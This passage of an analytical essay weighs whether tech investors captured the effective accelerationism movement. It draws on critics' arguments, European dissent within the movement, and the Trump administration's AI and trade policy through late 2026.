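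That version also focused more on America and the West. Andreessen wrote that America and its allies "should be strong and not weak", and the investor Joe Lonsdale described e/acc's aim as a cultural and then technological renaissance "in the West". The founders' *Notes* had been about intelligence spreading through the universe. But in March 2023 Verdon was already worrying about China's hold on metals and that Taiwan might be invaded before the United States had built enough chip factories, so the investors did not introduce geopolitics either.

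A spokesman more famous than the founders matters most if he leads the movement to a position they would not have taken. The most likely example is support for Donald Trump. Andreessen's manifesto had called Techno-Optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" with supporters on both the left and the right, and the founders said the same of e/acc based on their Twitter polls. A year later Andreessen backed Trump. Journalists then described him as an effective accelerationist who had backed Trump, which linked the label to a cause that its supporters on the left had not chosen. It isn't known whether the founders minded.

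### What the critics claim

Critics of e/acc disagree about what it is, and some of their arguments weaken the case for capture. In Truthdig, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that e/acc belongs to a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that Torres and Timnit Gebru call "TESCREAL". Its closest relative is longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Supporters of both want a much larger population that settles space and fear stagnation, and many accept that our descendants may be machines. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether governments should control it, which Torres calls a "family dispute".

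Turing Church, which is sympathetic to e/acc, gives this view some support by describing the movement as a continuation of the old extropian mailing lists. If Torres is right, e/acc's largest ambitions are older than both its founders and its investors, so neither group can have imposed them on the other. But most of what matters in Washington is a disagreement over government that looks small beside plans for the galaxy. Torres's account is therefore more useful for tracing the origins of e/acc's ideas than for working out who used them.

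White accuses the technology industry of self-interest, arguing that e/acc and effective altruism both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on what it wanted to do anyway. She finds it telling that these philosophies so often suit people who are getting rich. In her account, Andreessen wants to go back to a time when people admired technology founders and left them alone. She writes that his position was under threat in 2023 because workers were organising, legislators were considering new rules, and his firm's bets on cryptocurrency had hurt its reputation.

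White's argument is persuasive about Andreessen, who held most of these views before he met the founders. It is less persuasive about unknown engineers posting for a few hundred likes, although many of them also stood to gain from unrestricted AI. If White is right that investors only used e/acc to justify what they would have done anyway, then, oddly, capturing it gained them little beyond some good slogans.

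In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Jacob Metcalf (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that a shared commitment to accelerationism holds together the technology industry's alliance with the American far right. His main evidence is DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting operation inside the federal government, which he says had begun to replace civil servants with AI systems. He defines accelerationism as speeding up the forces that will bring down existing institutions, and he puts Nick Land, the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin, Verdon and Andreessen in one tradition.

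Andreessen had rejected that definition in the March Space, distinguishing himself from people who accelerate to break things. Metcalf could fairly reply that DOGE broke many things, whatever anyone had said in 2023. But he infers a common doctrine from the conduct of people who had plenty of other reasons to cooperate, such as lower taxes and government contracts. He calls e/acc's side of the AI argument "well-funded" but names no funder. He also credits Verdon with coining the label, although Verdon said in the March Space that he thought another member of the group, Zesty, had named it.

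Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis offers a more generous explanation, presenting accelerationism as an overdue correction to "years of doom and gloom" in Silicon Valley. On this account, the founders and the investors were both responding to a change of mood among technologists. That fits the March conversation, where the two sides found that they already agreed. But the essay doesn't explain why that mood led to free-market politics. Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, showed in *My techno-optimism* that it didn't have to. Writing a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he too expected technology to make the future vastly better, but he thought people had to choose which technologies to develop, because maximising profit would not lead to the right ones.

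### Supporters who went their own way

Some people inside the movement also disagreed with Andreessen. Erik Kannike, the chief strategy officer of an Estonian defence start-up, told Smith that he wanted a European version called "eu/acc". He thought thorough regulation was one of the European Union's strengths. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, set rules for how companies should behave, and although the data protection rules made more work for start-ups, he considered it "a good thing" for citizens to know who held their data. He was hardly a "decel", since he also wanted more nuclear power, less paper in public offices and easier access to capital.

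Arturo de Pablo, who was starting an AI company in Madrid, called the AI Act "complete nonsense"; Kannike's opposite opinion appeared in the same article. To him, effective accelerationism meant building things first, without thinking about regulation or safety, and working out how to control them later.

Nobody could expel Kannike or correct him, as one would expect in a movement without an organisation. A captured movement with staff and a budget could more easily have enforced an official position. But Kannike felt he needed a new name for his opinions, which suggests that by December 2023 people understood the old one to mean opposition to regulation. He disagreed with the founders as much as with Andreessen, so his case can't show that the investors overruled the founders. Smith quotes only three supporters, all at start-ups, so they are a poor guide to what European members thought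 in general.

### What the investors got from Trump

On 4 April 2025, less than three months into Trump's second term, 404 Media argued that technology leaders had backed him to get acceleration and got a "decel president" instead. The charge, as summarised in Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, was that Trump had set off a brain drain and imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies. Metcalf treated cuts to research budgets as a symptom of accelerationism, reasoning that the people making them expected AI to replace scientists. So critics have used rather similar evidence to argue both that accelerationists were running the government and that the government had betrayed them.

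Share prices that month support 404 Media. The Star's *Tech CEOs spent millions courting Trump* (2025) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lost 22% of their combined value since the inauguration, and that the government was about to go to court to break up Meta. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days In, Trump's Silicon Valley Romance Isn't What It Seemed* added Nvidia and Tesla and put the loss at $4.2 trillion, or 24%, by 21 April. But the biggest companies can lose value without technology slowing down. The movement's founders wanted many small competitors and might have welcomed an attempt to break up Meta.

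The investors had already got much of what they wanted on AI rules. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, and three days later he signed a second order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In July 2025 he announced an AI plan that *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) described as a victory for the industry. 404 Media's verdict was reasonable about trade and research in April 2025, but it soon looked premature about AI policy.

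Congress was much less helpful. Supporters of the industry tried to use the 2025 budget bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (according to the socialist site Workers' Voice, 2025). Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, kept pushing for national rules that would override state laws. According to a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev, they went around Congress and talked directly to the president, "from one billionaire to another". The article quotes Doug Calidas of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who contrasted them with experienced lobbyists for Google and Microsoft who knew what was politically possible.

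### The administration's policy in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to reconsider its anti-regulation programme. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that officials discussed having the government review new models before release. In *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz also blames staff turnover, turf battles and clashing opinions for disrupting the programme.

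Trump was due to sign an order on these reviews on 21 May, but backed out. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played a key part in persuading him. Sacks had recently left his White House post. The order posed little threat, since participation was voluntary and the text ruled out compulsory licensing, as Nonzero's *This Week's TACO* points out. Their opposition to even a voluntary scheme shows how little oversight they were prepared to accept.

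Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that accelerationists "still rule the roost" after what it called a brief flirtation with licensing the most powerful models. Licensing was one of the dangers bayeslord had named in March 2023. The founders and the investors were therefore still getting their way three years later on the question that probably mattered most to both.

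Five weeks before the November midterm elections, Altman, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders went to the White House to sign up to Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). In that summary, *MIT Technology Review* argues that access to the president and a say in their own regulation had blinded the leaders to polls showing rising hostility to Trump and opposition to AI in both parties.

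The midterms went badly for the industry's allies. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's judgement that anger about data centres and fear of AI helped Democrats win races across the country, and that some technology leaders were planning a new strategy. In *How Big Business Lost Its Big Bet on Trump*, De La Hoz (2026) had already called the business leaders who were supposed to restrain the president "paper tigers".

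The investors seem to have had real but narrow power. They could get a federal order delayed or weakened by talking to the president and the people around him. But they couldn't stop his tariffs, and the Senate, whose members have to worry about voters, voted against them almost unanimously. Kahn notes that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI, and CSIS found that most of the country disagreed with the administration's approach. If e/acc had built a large popular following, one would expect at least a few senators to have responded to it. There is also no sign that the movement helped the investors get their meetings. Sacks and Zuckerberg were influential because of who they were, and would presumably have lobbied against the May order even if e/acc had never existed.

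### The label in late 2026

People arguing about AI policy in 2026 often used the broader word "accelerationist", as CSIS did in its headline. Andreessen's 2025 podcast still used the old name, but it is unclear how many people keep "e/acc" in their profiles. Some of the movement's assumptions have become more widely accepted than its name. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that mainstream discussion now treats once-fringe beliefs about AI as settled fact, including that it is the most transformative technology of all time. Little of this change can be attributed to e/acc, because its opponents in AI safety were saying the same thing.

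The founders' old quarrel with effective altruists has also reached the government. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026, an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Four years earlier, mocking effective altruists had been a joke among a handful of anonymous accounts. The post didn't mention e/acc, and it is not evidence that anyone at the department had read the founders.

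Verdon's current position is harder to establish than Andreessen's. The Alliance for the Future lists him as a board member, so he presumably still opposes most AI regulation. He is the person best placed to say whether the investors took his movement somewhere he didn't want it to go, but no statement by him about the tariffs, the May order or the "Super Intelligence" agenda has come to light.
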